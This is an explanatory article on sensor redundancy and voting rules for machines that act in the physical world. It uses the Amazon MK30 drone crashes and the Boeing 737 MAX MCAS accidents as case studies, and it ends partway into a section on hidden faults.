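# When a robot must have all of its sensor channels: redundancy requirements for AI systems that act in the physical world

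## What does it mean for a machine to need all of its input channels?

A robot, a drone or a driverless car acts on data from its sensors, which turn physical quantities such as distance, light or wheel rotation into signals a computer can process. Sensors break, get dirty and give false readings, and a machine that acts on a false reading near people can injure someone. Engineers therefore often use several sensors, and sometimes they add an all-channels rule, which lets the machine act only while every listed sensor channel is present, healthy and permitting the action. The machine then stops when any one channel drops out, even if the others would have been enough.

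The looser phrase "needs all its sensors" covers several different arrangements, only some of which protect people.

### Channels and how they fail

A channel is the complete path from a sensor through its processing to a signal that can permit or forbid an action. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, describes one such path. A sensor detects that a machine is running too fast and signals programmable electronics, which command output relays to cut power to the motor. The machine then comes to rest, which is its safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A relay whose contacts have welded shut disables this channel just as a failed sensor would. Two cameras that feed one computer are therefore not two full channels, because one fault in the computer can corrupt both signals.

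A machine has redundancy when more than one channel can do the same safety job. Two laser scanners of the same model are redundant, but fog thick enough to blind one will probably blind the other. A laser scanner and a radar provide diverse redundancy. They work on different physical principles, so they are less likely to fail together, though one cause can still disable both. Complementary sensors each supply information that the others lack, so none can replace another. Stanford ASL's *Sensor Fusion*, a set of robotics course notes, gives the example of using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for short ranges and radar for long ones.

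A sensor channel can fail while still sending a signal. In *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish project on how to show that automated vehicles are safe, Warg (2020) recommends examining each vehicle function with a set of guide words: omission or commission, too early or too late, too much or too little. For a sensor channel, omission means no signal, as when a cable comes loose, and is the easiest failure to notice. A late value describes surroundings that have since changed. A stuck value is harder to notice, because a distance reading frozen at four metres stays correct as long as nothing moves.

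A channel can also return values that are plausible but wrong. For example, a working laser scanner can report the distance to the wall behind a glass door because its beam passes through the glass. Channels can also stop detecting things in certain conditions and work again an hour later. Vinnova's *Quantifying Sensor Surface Contamination for Safe Vehicle Automation*, the summary of a project that ended in May 2026, reports that moisture, dust and snow affect automotive radar as well as other exterior vehicle sensors.

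### Combining sensors is not the same as requiring them to agree

Most robots use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the world. Elmenreich (2002), in *Sensor Fusion in Time-Triggered Systems*, lists wider coverage, less uncertainty and better resolution among the benefits. But the basic arithmetic of fusion does not check the sensors against each other.

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and return the readings y₁ and y₂, with random errors whose standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, the best combined estimate is a weighted average:

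μ = (y₁σ₂² + y₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and the variance of that estimate is

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The more precise sensor gets more weight, and the combined uncertainty is smaller than either sensor's own. Stanford ASL uses the example of a car whose lidar measures its position with a standard deviation of 0.5 and whose satellite receiver measures it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these are in metres, the formula gives a combined standard deviation of about 0.098 metres, slightly better than the receiver alone.

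If the satellite reading now jumps ten metres to one side while the lidar stays right, the combined estimate moves by about 9.6 metres. The computed uncertainty stays at 0.098 metres, even though the sensors disagree by a hundred times that figure, because the formula for σ² does not include the readings themselves. Practical systems add tests that throw out wild readings, but someone has to design those tests separately. A machine can therefore use all of its sensors all of the time and still have no rule that stops it when one is wrong.

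### Four senses of "needs all"

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes between shelves. A laser scanner at shin height sweeps a horizontal plane and measures the distance to any object in it. A forward-facing camera covers the space above that plane. Encoders count the wheels' turns, and the computer uses these counts to work out speed and distance travelled. The robot's maker says that it needs all three types of sensor.

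The maker may mean that each sensor supplies information the others lack. The scanner measures distances, the camera reads shelf labels and detects overhanging objects, and the encoders measure how far the robot has gone. Without the camera, the robot cannot do its job because it cannot find shelf 14, but it might still move safely enough down an aisle to avoid hitting anyone's legs.

Or the maker may mean that all channels must agree before an action. The robot enters an aisle only if the scanner channel reports the floor clear, the camera channel reports the aisle clear and the encoder channel reports a speed below the limit. These channels measure different things, so "agree" here cannot mean equal readings. It means that each one permits the action, and a single refusal is enough to hold the robot where it is. (Milder rules accept a majority.)

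A health requirement is weaker in one way, because it doesn't matter what the channels report about the aisle, and stricter in another, because each channel must pass a test of its own working order before the robot starts and at intervals while it runs. The truck in Warg's report works somewhat like this. Its automated system takes over on the motorway only after it has determined that it can drive there, and it keeps monitoring whether conditions remain within its operational design domain, the weather, roads and speeds it was designed for. When those conditions are about to end, the system signals the driver to take back control, and if the driver does not respond, it brakes to a standstill in its lane.

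Finally, the robot may have a learned controller, a neural network that takes in all three data streams and outputs wheel speeds. If its training data always included a working camera, it may drive badly without one. Nobody wrote a rule requiring the camera, so nothing makes the robot stop when the camera fails.

Three mishaps separate these meanings.

| Mishap | Each sensor supplies different information | All channels must permit the action | All channels must be healthy | Learned controller trained with all three |
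| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera cable comes loose | Cannot find the shelf, can still avoid legs | Stops | Stops or does not start | May keep driving, badly |
| The camera software classifies a shadow as a pallet; the scanner reports a clear floor | Steers round the shadow | Stops | Keeps driving | Depends on its training |
| The camera image freezes on an empty aisle; a forklift's raised tines lie ahead, above the scanner's plane | Hits the tines | Hits the tines | Stops only if the test detects frozen images | Probably hits the tines |

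The loose cable would stop the robot under either a health rule, which requires every channel to be working, or a permission rule, which requires every channel to signal that the robot may proceed. The shadow would stop it only under the permission rule, because every channel is working but one signals that the robot should not proceed. The all-channels rule includes both requirements, so the robot stops in both cases.

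In the forklift case, all three channels permit the movement, but the robot still drives into the tines. The scanner misses the tines because its beam passes under them, and the encoders do not detect obstacles at all. Requiring all three channels to agree protects against a false "clear" only if at least two of them can detect the hazard. Adding required channels therefore does not by itself add protection, and a buyer who hears "triple-checked" should ask which hazards each channel can detect.

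### A spare keeps the machine running

The all-channels rule deliberately makes a machine depend on every sensor. Redundancy, by contrast, usually means having a spare that takes over when something fails, and Elmenreich uses the word in this sense. Any sensor has limits and may drop out, so on his view an application should never depend on particular sensor information, and many fusion algorithms can keep the application running at a reduced level of service after a failure.

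Safety standards distinguish fault tolerance from safe failure. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, a manufacturer's guide that quotes the international standards, defines fault tolerance as the ability to keep performing a required function in the presence of faults or errors. It defines a safe failure as one that results in the spurious operation of the safety function. If the warehouse robot's camera fails and the robot halts in an empty aisle, the camera has failed safely, but the robot has not tolerated the fault.

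Suppose a robot has three sensor channels, each out of service for one hour in a hundred, independently of the others. The robot stands still for about one hour in a million if it can run on any one channel, but for about three hours in a hundred if it needs all three. Requiring all three prevents a single false "clear" from setting the robot moving, as long as another channel detects the danger. A robot that needs a "clear" from only one channel will move even if that channel is wrong. The all-channels rule therefore causes more needless stops (stops when no danger is present) but fewer missed hazards, in which the machine acts although a danger is present.

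Better engineering can reduce unnecessary stops but probably not eliminate them. When the camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the scanner channel reports a clear floor and the camera channel withholds permission to move. The same happens when a working camera detects real fork tines that the scanner misses. The logic that combines the permissions receives identical inputs in both cases, so a rule that lets the robot drive through the shadow would also let it drive into the tines.

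Requiring sensors to agree does not guarantee caution, because the error this prevents depends on which action needs their agreement. For the warehouse robot that action is moving, and in automatic emergency braking it is braking. Automotive IQ's *Are We There Yet?*, a trade article, quotes Andy Whydell of the car-parts supplier ZF TRW, who favours two or three independent sensing technologies because they help to eliminate false positives, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there. If a car brakes only when camera and radar both report an obstacle, needless stops become rarer and missed hazards more common, the reverse of the warehouse case. Whydell does not propose so strict a rule. He would let the system respond more aggressively when, for instance, the camera detects a pedestrian stepping out at low speed.

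A machine with a weakened sensor can also operate more cautiously instead of stopping. Johansson, Alissa and colleagues, in a 2017 paper on the safe use of sensors in autonomous vehicles, argue that an automated vehicle can make up for lower sensor capability by driving more slowly or keeping larger distances. In their design, each sensor determines its own capability, and the vehicle uses the result in its driving decisions. This approach is less strict than the all-channels rule, but it works only if each sensor assesses its capability correctly.

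### Cameras, lidar and radar overlap without being duplicates

The fork tines raise the question of when one kind of sensor in a real vehicle can replace or check another. Warg observes that when traditional safety engineering considers redundancy at all, it assumes complete redundancy, meaning that either channel can do the whole job. That assumption fits two identical speed sensors on one shaft, but not a camera and a radar.

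Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, a paper from the same Swedish project, introduced the term incomplete redundancy for this situation, in which data from different sensors partly overlap and the overlap changes with the environment. Each sensor has a defined responsibility and contributes a subset of the information. The designer must then argue that the subsets together meet a safety requirement that no single sensor meets. The paper explains that this became pressing with level 4 of the usual scale of driving automation, where the system must deal with its own failures. A driver-assistance system, by contrast, may stop operating after a sensor failure because the human driver can take over.

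Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) build on this work in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*. They say camera, lidar and radar give "overlapping but non-equivalent information", and they judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. Their method gives each sensor a score q between 0 and 1 for a given capability, operating condition and assumed fault. The joint score for the three sensors is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), and a design passes only if this score stays above a set minimum after the fault.

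In an invented example, a car's camera scores 0.9 at detecting a car ahead, and its lidar and radar score 0.8 each. The joint score is 0.996, and it falls only to 0.96 without the camera. For reading the colour of a traffic light, the camera scores 0.9 and the other two sensors score zero, so the joint score falls from 0.9 to zero without the camera. The same three sensors are therefore redundant for detecting a car but complementary for reading a traffic light.

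Ferreira and Fallahi then repeat the test for each region around the vehicle, because a vehicle can keep a capability overall but lose it in the direction where it is needed. They warn that the joint score is not a probability and that faults that weaken several sensors at once need separate treatment. Their case study also uses synthetic values, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't establish how redundant any real car is.

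The overlap between sensors also depends on distance. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats lidar data on nearby objects as redundant where the cameras already cover them well, and keeps the lidar data on objects that are distant or only partly visible. It aims to trim datasets for object detection, so it uses "redundant" to mean surplus. A safety engineer would want to keep much of the data this method discards, because when two sensors detect the same object, comparing their data can reveal an error in one of them.

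To handle all this, the Swedish project proposed safety contracts, which state what a sensor guarantees under particular environmental or operating conditions. The vehicle's model of its surroundings would keep track of how well each sensor can currently detect things, so that later decisions could take this into account. Warg concedes that the project found no complete solution, and lists a solid mathematical description of incomplete redundancy among the tasks for future research. Going through the hazards sensor by sensor is still useful without such a description. For the warehouse robot, it would show within minutes that only the camera covers raised fork tines and that no rule for combining the three existing channels can fix this, though adding a second scanner, tilted upwards, might.

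## What goes wrong when a machine acts on a single channel?

On 16 December 2024, two delivery drones switched off their propellers high above a test range in Oregon because their software registered them as being on the ground. In 2018, the flight software of a Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor on the fuselage wrongly indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both cases the sensor channel appeared to be working. It kept sending physically possible values, and the software acted on them.

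### Two drones that "landed" in mid-air

Amazon built the MK30 drone to carry parcels of up to five pounds, drop them from about 13 feet and fly home to land by itself. At the end of a landing, the software has to switch off the propellers. Doing this in the air would destroy the drone, so the software must first detect whether the drone has touched down.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report in full, describes the crashes of two MK30 drones. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone, running newly updated software, dropped its package at a mock house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet its lidar gave a false reading, which the software treated as a touchdown. The software cut power to all six propellers, and the drone fell. Four minutes later the second drone did the same at 183 feet,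 above a taxiway. Ignoring air resistance, the falls would have taken about 3.7 and 3.4 seconds.

Almost any other measure of height would have contradicted the lidar. A barometer, which estimates height from air pressure, can easily distinguish 217 feet from zero, and so can a satellite receiver. A contact switch on the drone's underside would have shown that nothing was touching it. Amazon has not explained how the landing software used the drone's other instruments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the MK30 had a contradicting measurement and did not use it.

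RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the record of one of the crashes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The board lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the board also told the New York Post that the drones wrongly determined they had touched down because of an incorrect altitude reading from the new software.

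Rain's role is less certain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that the drones were flying through light rain, which Amazon had advertised the MK30 as able to do. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause covers only the update and the wrong altitude, so it doesn't settle the question. The remedy depends on which account is right. If raindrops reflected the laser light, the drone needed a second sensor that rain doesn't disturb. If the new software produced wrong heights in dry air, any channel that didn't depend on that software might have been enough.

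### The missing switches

The best-known claim about the crashes is that a backup like the one on Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, might have prevented them. It comes from three people familiar with the crashes, whom Bloomberg did not name. The MK27 also measured its height with lidar, but it had two "squat switches" as well, metal prongs on its underside that push in when the drone touches the ground. Such switches are common in aircraft landing gear. One of the unnamed people said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30.

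On that description, the older check would have worked. The lidar would have indicated a landing, but both switches would have been hanging in the air. With only one of the three sensors indicating a landing, the propellers would have kept turning.

Nobody has established why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg noted that engineers often remove parts they consider redundant in order to save money and weight. One of its sources suggested that the reason was a change in delivery method, since Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops parcels from the air. The MK30 still has to land at its base, though, and the first crash happened during such a landing. Documents from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe the drone as having redundancy for its critical systems, but that general description doesn't specify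 which channels have to confirm a touchdown.

Amazon rejects the argument about the switches. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, called the reporting misleading, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her objection is fair, because nobody has rerun the flights with switches fitted, but it doesn't address the NTSB's finding about the altitude reading. Kudrna also said Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs to eliminate the possibility that an errant lidar reading causes an accident, which suggests that such a reading could cause one before. She declined to describe how the new arrangement works. The FAA approved it in March 2025.

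Amazon had meanwhile found another source of false altitude readings. It paused all drone deliveries on 17 January 2025, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the December incident was "not the primary reason". In a blog post about the pause, Amazon explained that dust in Phoenix could disturb an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong reading of its position relative to the ground. The company said this had never caused a safety problem in flight.

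The same post describes how Amazon tests the MK30. Engineers stop one of its motors in flight, or disable the main flight computer to see whether the backup takes over. Both tests simulate a part that stops working. In December, however, the lidar channel was still sending height readings, so there was no dead component for a backup to replace.

### MCAS and the single vane

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, that line up with the airflow.

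Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the summary of the FAA's review (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft neared a stall or manoeuvred hard. Boeing corrected the feel with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If the angle of attack then passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command, so the longest command lasted just over nine seconds.

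The original MCAS took data from only one vane at a time, according to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement vane that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by the FAA, could not determine whether mechanics had properly tested the vane when they installed it.

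In flight the vane gave an angle of attack that was too high. The unit that processes the vane's signal can detect a broken or shorted circuit, but this circuit was intact, so the unit labeled the value "valid" and passed it on. The value was above the threshold, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the stabilizer back. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later, because the vane still indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. To use invented numbers, if each command moved it 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of place after four rounds. In the real accident the error grew until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with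 the control column alone. The aircraft crashed and all 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA wrote its summary before Ethiopia's investigators had published a final report, but it traces the nose-down commands in this crash and the earlier crash of Lion Air Flight 610 to wrong data from a single angle-of-attack vane on each aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes MCAS, the flight control function that issued those commands, as the main contributing cause of both crashes.

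The aircraft had a second channel, a vane on the other side of the fuselage whose readings would have differed from the faulty vane's, but MCAS did not use it as a check. Boeing had also intended every MAX to show a cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two vanes differed. The message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

That left the pilots as the check on MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on the flight before the accident, and that crew had used two cutout switches to shut off the stabilizer motor and flown on to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could do the same, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. Four months later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. One crew's success was weak evidence of how other crews would cope when a faulty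 vane set off several cockpit warnings at once. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out such a procedure.

### How the redesigned MCAS uses both vanes

In the redesign, each flight control computer compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables the entire speed-trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight, and a warning light comes on.

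Boeing had to allow some difference between the two vanes' readings, because the vanes have mechanical and electrical tolerances and air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage in a manoeuvre. It set the 5.5-degree limit to allow for these effects while still catching errors large enough to trigger MCAS. An error of four degrees in one vane can therefore pass the comparison.

A second step deals with a vane whose value swings back and forth within the limit. The software compares the two current values and its own previous output, and keeps the middle one. For example, if the previous output was 4 degrees and the left vane stays at 4 while the right vane swings between 1 and 7, the middle value is always 4 and the swings never reach MCAS. An average of the two vanes would swing between 2.5 and 5.5 degrees.

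Boeing's *737 Updates* says the computers compare both sensors before MCAS activates, and Aviation Today (2020) says inputs from both are required. According to the FAA's fuller description, however, MCAS continues with one sensor alone when the electronics detect that the other's circuit has failed.

| State of the two vanes | Redesigned MCAS | Strict all-channels rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both valid, within 5.5 degrees of each other | Available | Available |
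| Both labelled valid, more than 5.5 degrees apart for the set time | Off for the rest of the flight | Off |
| One has a detected circuit failure | Available, using the other vane | Off |
| Both wrong by a similar amount | Can act on the wrong value, within limits | Can act on the wrong value |

The exception in the third row lets MCAS and the speed-trim system stay available after the electronics have identified a fault. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. But until the aircraft lands, MCAS acts on one vane, as it did in 2018.

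Further changes make this tolerable, and they would help even if both vanes were wrong. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. The software also tracks how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first activated, and it disables MCAS while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

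With MCAS switched off, the aircraft does not meet the rules on control feel, which is why Boeing had to keep the function. But the affected manoeuvres lie outside normal flight, and the FAA had the aircraft's stall behaviour tested with and without MCAS. Pilots can finish the flight without it, so "off" is an acceptable state for MCAS, unlike for the engines.

Boeing also made the standby flight computer repeat the active computer's stabilizer calculation. If the results differ for a total of one second, the standby computer can block the active one's commands. The standby computer switches to the active one's input data for this comparison, so the check can detect a faulty computer but not a bad vane. During Boeing's test flights, the check triggered a warning light because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software.

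### Why the errors did so much damage

Each false value looked like the event the software was designed to respond to. The lidar should read a height of zero at the end of every landing, and MCAS exists to respond to a high angle of attack. Both values would have passed a simple check of whether they were possible.

The drone's error might have been detectable without a second sensor. If the lidar had given a height near 217 feet just before the false reading, comparing the two would have shown a descent that no drone can make. This is a guess, because Amazon has not published the readings. The Lion Air vane's error would have been harder to catch this way, because a miscalibrated sensor can be off by about the same amount from the start, with no sudden jump.

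The actions were also hard to undo, though to different degrees. A drone that shuts off its propellers has less than four seconds to restart them. Pilots could reverse a single MCAS command with the trim switches, but the danger came from repeated commands. Boeing's redesign therefore made false activations less likely and kept any activation small enough for a pilot to overcome. Designers of other machines can use both methods. A robot arm that moves slowly and with little force may need less confirmation before it moves than one that can crush a hand.

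Waiting for confirmation, by contrast, would have done very little harm. An airliner can fly without MCAS, and a drone can usually keep its propellers turning for a few more seconds while another sensor confirms the landing. Waiting is riskier once the drone has landed, because a jammed squat switch could leave exposed propellers spinning near a member of staff. The MK27's reported two-of-three check would have tolerated one jammed switch, but a rule requiring all three sensors would not.

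### Where a second channel might have changed nothing

The two drones show the limits of simple duplication. They carried separate lidars, ran the same new software, and failed in the same way within four minutes. If one drone had carried both lidars, both might well have wrongly indicated that it was on the ground. Comparing the MAX's two vanes could also miss an error if one cause, such as a repeated repair error, shifted both in the same direction.

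In both cases someone had also introduced the fault during a change, once in a software update and once in a repair, so better checking at that stage was another possible defence. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a final independent check to its repair instructions for the vane, and the FAA required airlines to test both vanes on every MAX before it flew again. Amazon was testing its update on a closed range, where a falling drone was unlikely to hit anyone.

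These accidents are well known because a single channel failed badly, so they also don't show how often single channels fail or how often a two-channel design would have stopped needlessly. A fair comparison of the designs would have to count the uneventful flights and the needless stops as well.

A later MK30 accident resembles the warehouse robot's collision with the fork tines. In October 2025, months after the FAA had approved the new altitude sensing, two MK30s struck the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. FLYING reported, based on the NTSB's preliminary reports, that the first drone last broadcast an altitude of about 200 feet, the height planned for the flight. This suggests that the drone was flying at the right height and the crane was in its way, so another height sensor would probably not have prevented the collision.

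## How many channels should have to agree before the machine acts?

The 737 MAX had a second vane that the original MCAS did not use, so adding a channel is not enough. Designers must also decide how many channels must permit an action before the machine takes it. That number sets the balance between missed hazards and needless stops, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calls "misses" and "ghosts".

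### The arithmetic of voting

Let d be the chance that a channel permits a movement when a hazard is present, and s the chance that it refuses when the way is clear. For simplicity, assume that all channels have the same d and s, that each can detect the hazard, and that their errors are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, so the figures below are best cases. Even the most diverse neural networks that Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) made errors with a correlation close to 0.60.

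If all n channels must permit the movement, the machine misses a hazard only when every channel misses it, which has a chance of dⁿ. But it stops needlessly in a clear aisle if even one channel raises a false alarm. Each channel has a chance of 1 − s of not raising one, so the chance of a needless stop is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If one channel's permission is enough for the machine to move, a single miss lets it move, so the chance of a missed hazard is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The machine stops needlessly only if every channel gives a false alarm at once, which has a chance of sⁿ.

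A two-of-three rule fails, in either direction, when at least two channels make the same error. Let x stand for d or s. Exactly two channels can err in three ways, each with chance x²(1 − x), and all three err with chance x³. The rule therefore fails with chance 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³.

For any other k-of-n rule, the chance of a missed hazard is the sum of C(n, j) dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels out of n. The chance of a needless stop is the same sum with s in place of d and j starting at n − k + 1, the smallest number of refusals that blocks the movement.

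With d = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the rules compare as follows.

| Channels that must permit the movement | Chance of missing a hazard that is present | Chance of stopping when the way is clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Either of two | 0.0199 | 0.0004 |
| All of two | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |
| Any one of three | 0.0297 | 0.000008 |
| Two of three | 0.000298 | 0.001184 |
| All of three | 0.000001 | 0.0588 |
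| Three of four | 0.000004 | 0.0023 |

Suppose the warehouse robot enters 200 clear aisles in a shift. With one channel, it stops needlessly about four times. If all three channels must permit each entry, it stops needlessly about twelve times. With two-of-three voting, it stops needlessly about once every four shifts.

Two-of-three voting produces fewer missed hazards and fewer needless stops than a single channel whenever x is below one half. Requiring all three channels to agree, rather than two, cuts missed hazards by a factor of about 300 but multiplies needless stops by about 50. A designer who can afford a fourth channel can ease this tradeoff by requiring three permissions out of four, which gives about four times as many missed hazards as requiring all three out of three but only a twenty-fifth of the needless stops.

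For identical, independent sensors that each give a yes or a no, *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) identifies a k-of-n rule as the best way to combine their verdicts, because only the number of yes votes carries information. The designer then only has to choose k.

### When the channels are not alike

A camera, a lidar and a radar will not have the same error rates. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of their examples is a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of these three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters the first sensor misses nobody, the second misses one pedestrian and the third misses two. A clean record over 1,000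 encounters doesn't prove a failure chance of zero, so the authors estimate the three chances as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. For unequal channels the two-of-three formula becomes

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

which here gives about 0.000011. To support the same figure by testing the car as a whole, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as many encounters. The authors chose the numbers for clarity rather than realism, and the saving depends on the sensors failing independently.

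Majority voting fails when most of the channels cannot detect the hazard. The warehouse robot's scanner and wheel encoders cannot detect a forklift's raised tines, so each has a miss probability of 1. If the camera misses the tines one time in a hundred, the same formula gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 1 − 0.02 = 1. The robot always hits the tines, because the scanner and the encoders both permit the movement and two permissions are enough. If all three channels must permit the movement, the probability of a collision is 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01.

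A majority rule suits channels that can all detect the same hazards. When only one channel can detect a particular hazard, that channel needs to be able to stop the machine on its own. This is a strong argument for requiring all channels to agree before a machine with complementary sensors acts.

But the all-channels rule also lets a poor sensor stop the machine. Suppose two good channels have d = 0.01 and s = 0.02, and a third misses 30% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 10% of clear aisles. Adding the third channel reduces missed hazards from 10 to 3 in 100,000 but raises needless stops from about 4% to 13.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed hazard would do.

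### Weighing the two errors

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine both errors into one expected loss. Applied to the robot, their formula is

loss = S + κM,

where S is the chance of a needless stop in a clear aisle and M the chance of missing a hazard that is present. The weight κ is the odds that a hazard is present, multiplied by the cost of a missed hazard relative to that of a needless stop. Li and Hai prove that a higher κ never calls for a laxer rule.

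For the three-channel robot in the table, one permission is enough when κ is below about 0.04. Requiring two of three is best when κ is between about 0.04 and 194, and requiring all three is best above that. If one aisle in a thousand contains a hazard, κ reaches 194 when a missed hazard costs about 194,000 times as much as a needless stop. If a stop costs one euro in lost time, requiring all three channels makes sense for a hazard that could maim someone but not for one that could only dent a box. Two-of-three voting is best over a wide range of κ, which helps explain its appeal, although the example of the tines shows how much it depends on every channel being able to detect the hazard.

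Li and Hai also tested whether setting the threshold by how serious each kind of error is works better than a simple majority. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. Even with errors assumed to be independent, these thresholds reduced the loss by about 13% compared with majority voting. Allowing for shared errors brought a smaller further reduction. Scanners checking floors are very different from language models checking programs, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but a majority rule would still ignore how serious each kind of error is.

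### Every required channel is another thing that can break

The chances d and s describe channels that are in service. Under the all-channels rule, a channel that is out of service also stops the machine, so each added channel increases downtime. If each channel is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, a machine that needs n channels is available 0.99ⁿ of the time, which is 95.1% for five channels and 90.4% for ten. In a 16-hour working day, requiring five channels causes about 47 minutes of downtime, compared with about ten minutes for one. For the five-channel machine to be available 99% of the time, each channel would have to be available about 99.8% of the time.

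Using different kinds of channels can cause a machine to stop even when all of them work. *The Safety Shell* (2023) discusses a driverless-car design that compares different perception systems and switches to a fallback channel when they disagree. According to the paper, the design's main drawback is that many insignificant differences between the systems can trigger the switch and stop the vehicle. For example, one system might place a parked van 20 centimetres to the left of where another does. A wider tolerance, like the one Boeing set for the MAX's two vanes, would prevent some of these stops but also let larger errors go undetected.

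Needless stops can cause lost production, extra strain on equipment, and danger during the restart, according to *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides on industrial safety systems. They add that false alarms can destroy confidence in the safety system, and operators who no longer trust a safeguard may bypass it. A rule that seems stricter can therefore protect people less in practice, and the loss formula above doesn't account for this.

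### Why "1oo2" means that both must permit

Engineers of industrial shutdown systems count votes to stop rather than votes to act. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide to these systems by the consultancy Kenexis, explains that "1oo2", short for one out of two, means that a vote from either of two devices shuts down the plant. The plant therefore runs only while both devices permit it. Under "2oo2", the plant stops only when both devices vote to stop, so one permission keeps it running. A reader who takes "2oo2" to mean that both channels must approve the motion will therefore choose the less safe arrangement.

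A system that stops when k of its n channels vote to stop needs n − k + 1 permissions to move. Under 2oo3 logic, two of the three channels must agree either to stop or to move. A US nuclear plant's safety report, *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, describes two-out-of-four logic for part of the reactor's emergency shutdown system, which corresponds to three permissions out of four.

Many shutdown systems keep the machine running only while current flows, so a loss of power stops it. For 1oo2, the engineer wires two switches in series, and the current stops when either one opens. A broken wire has the same effect as an open switch, so this circuit enforces the all-channels rule without any software. For 2oo2, the engineer wires the switches in parallel, so if one opens, current still flows through the other. If the contacts of one switch weld shut, the other cannot stop the machine.

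Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, a chip-maker's blog post, notes that the international standard IEC 61508-6 also defines a "1oo2D" arrangement (the D refers to diagnostics). In normal operation, both of its channels must call for the safety function before that function activates. Other documents use the same label differently, so a buyer should ask what happens when exactly one channel votes to stop.

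### Faults that stay hidden until the next test

A welded relay gives no sign of trouble until the machine has to stop. For such faults, engineers calculate the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safety function does not work when someone needs it. Let λ be the rate at which a channel develops dangerous faults without detecting them, and T the time between full tests.

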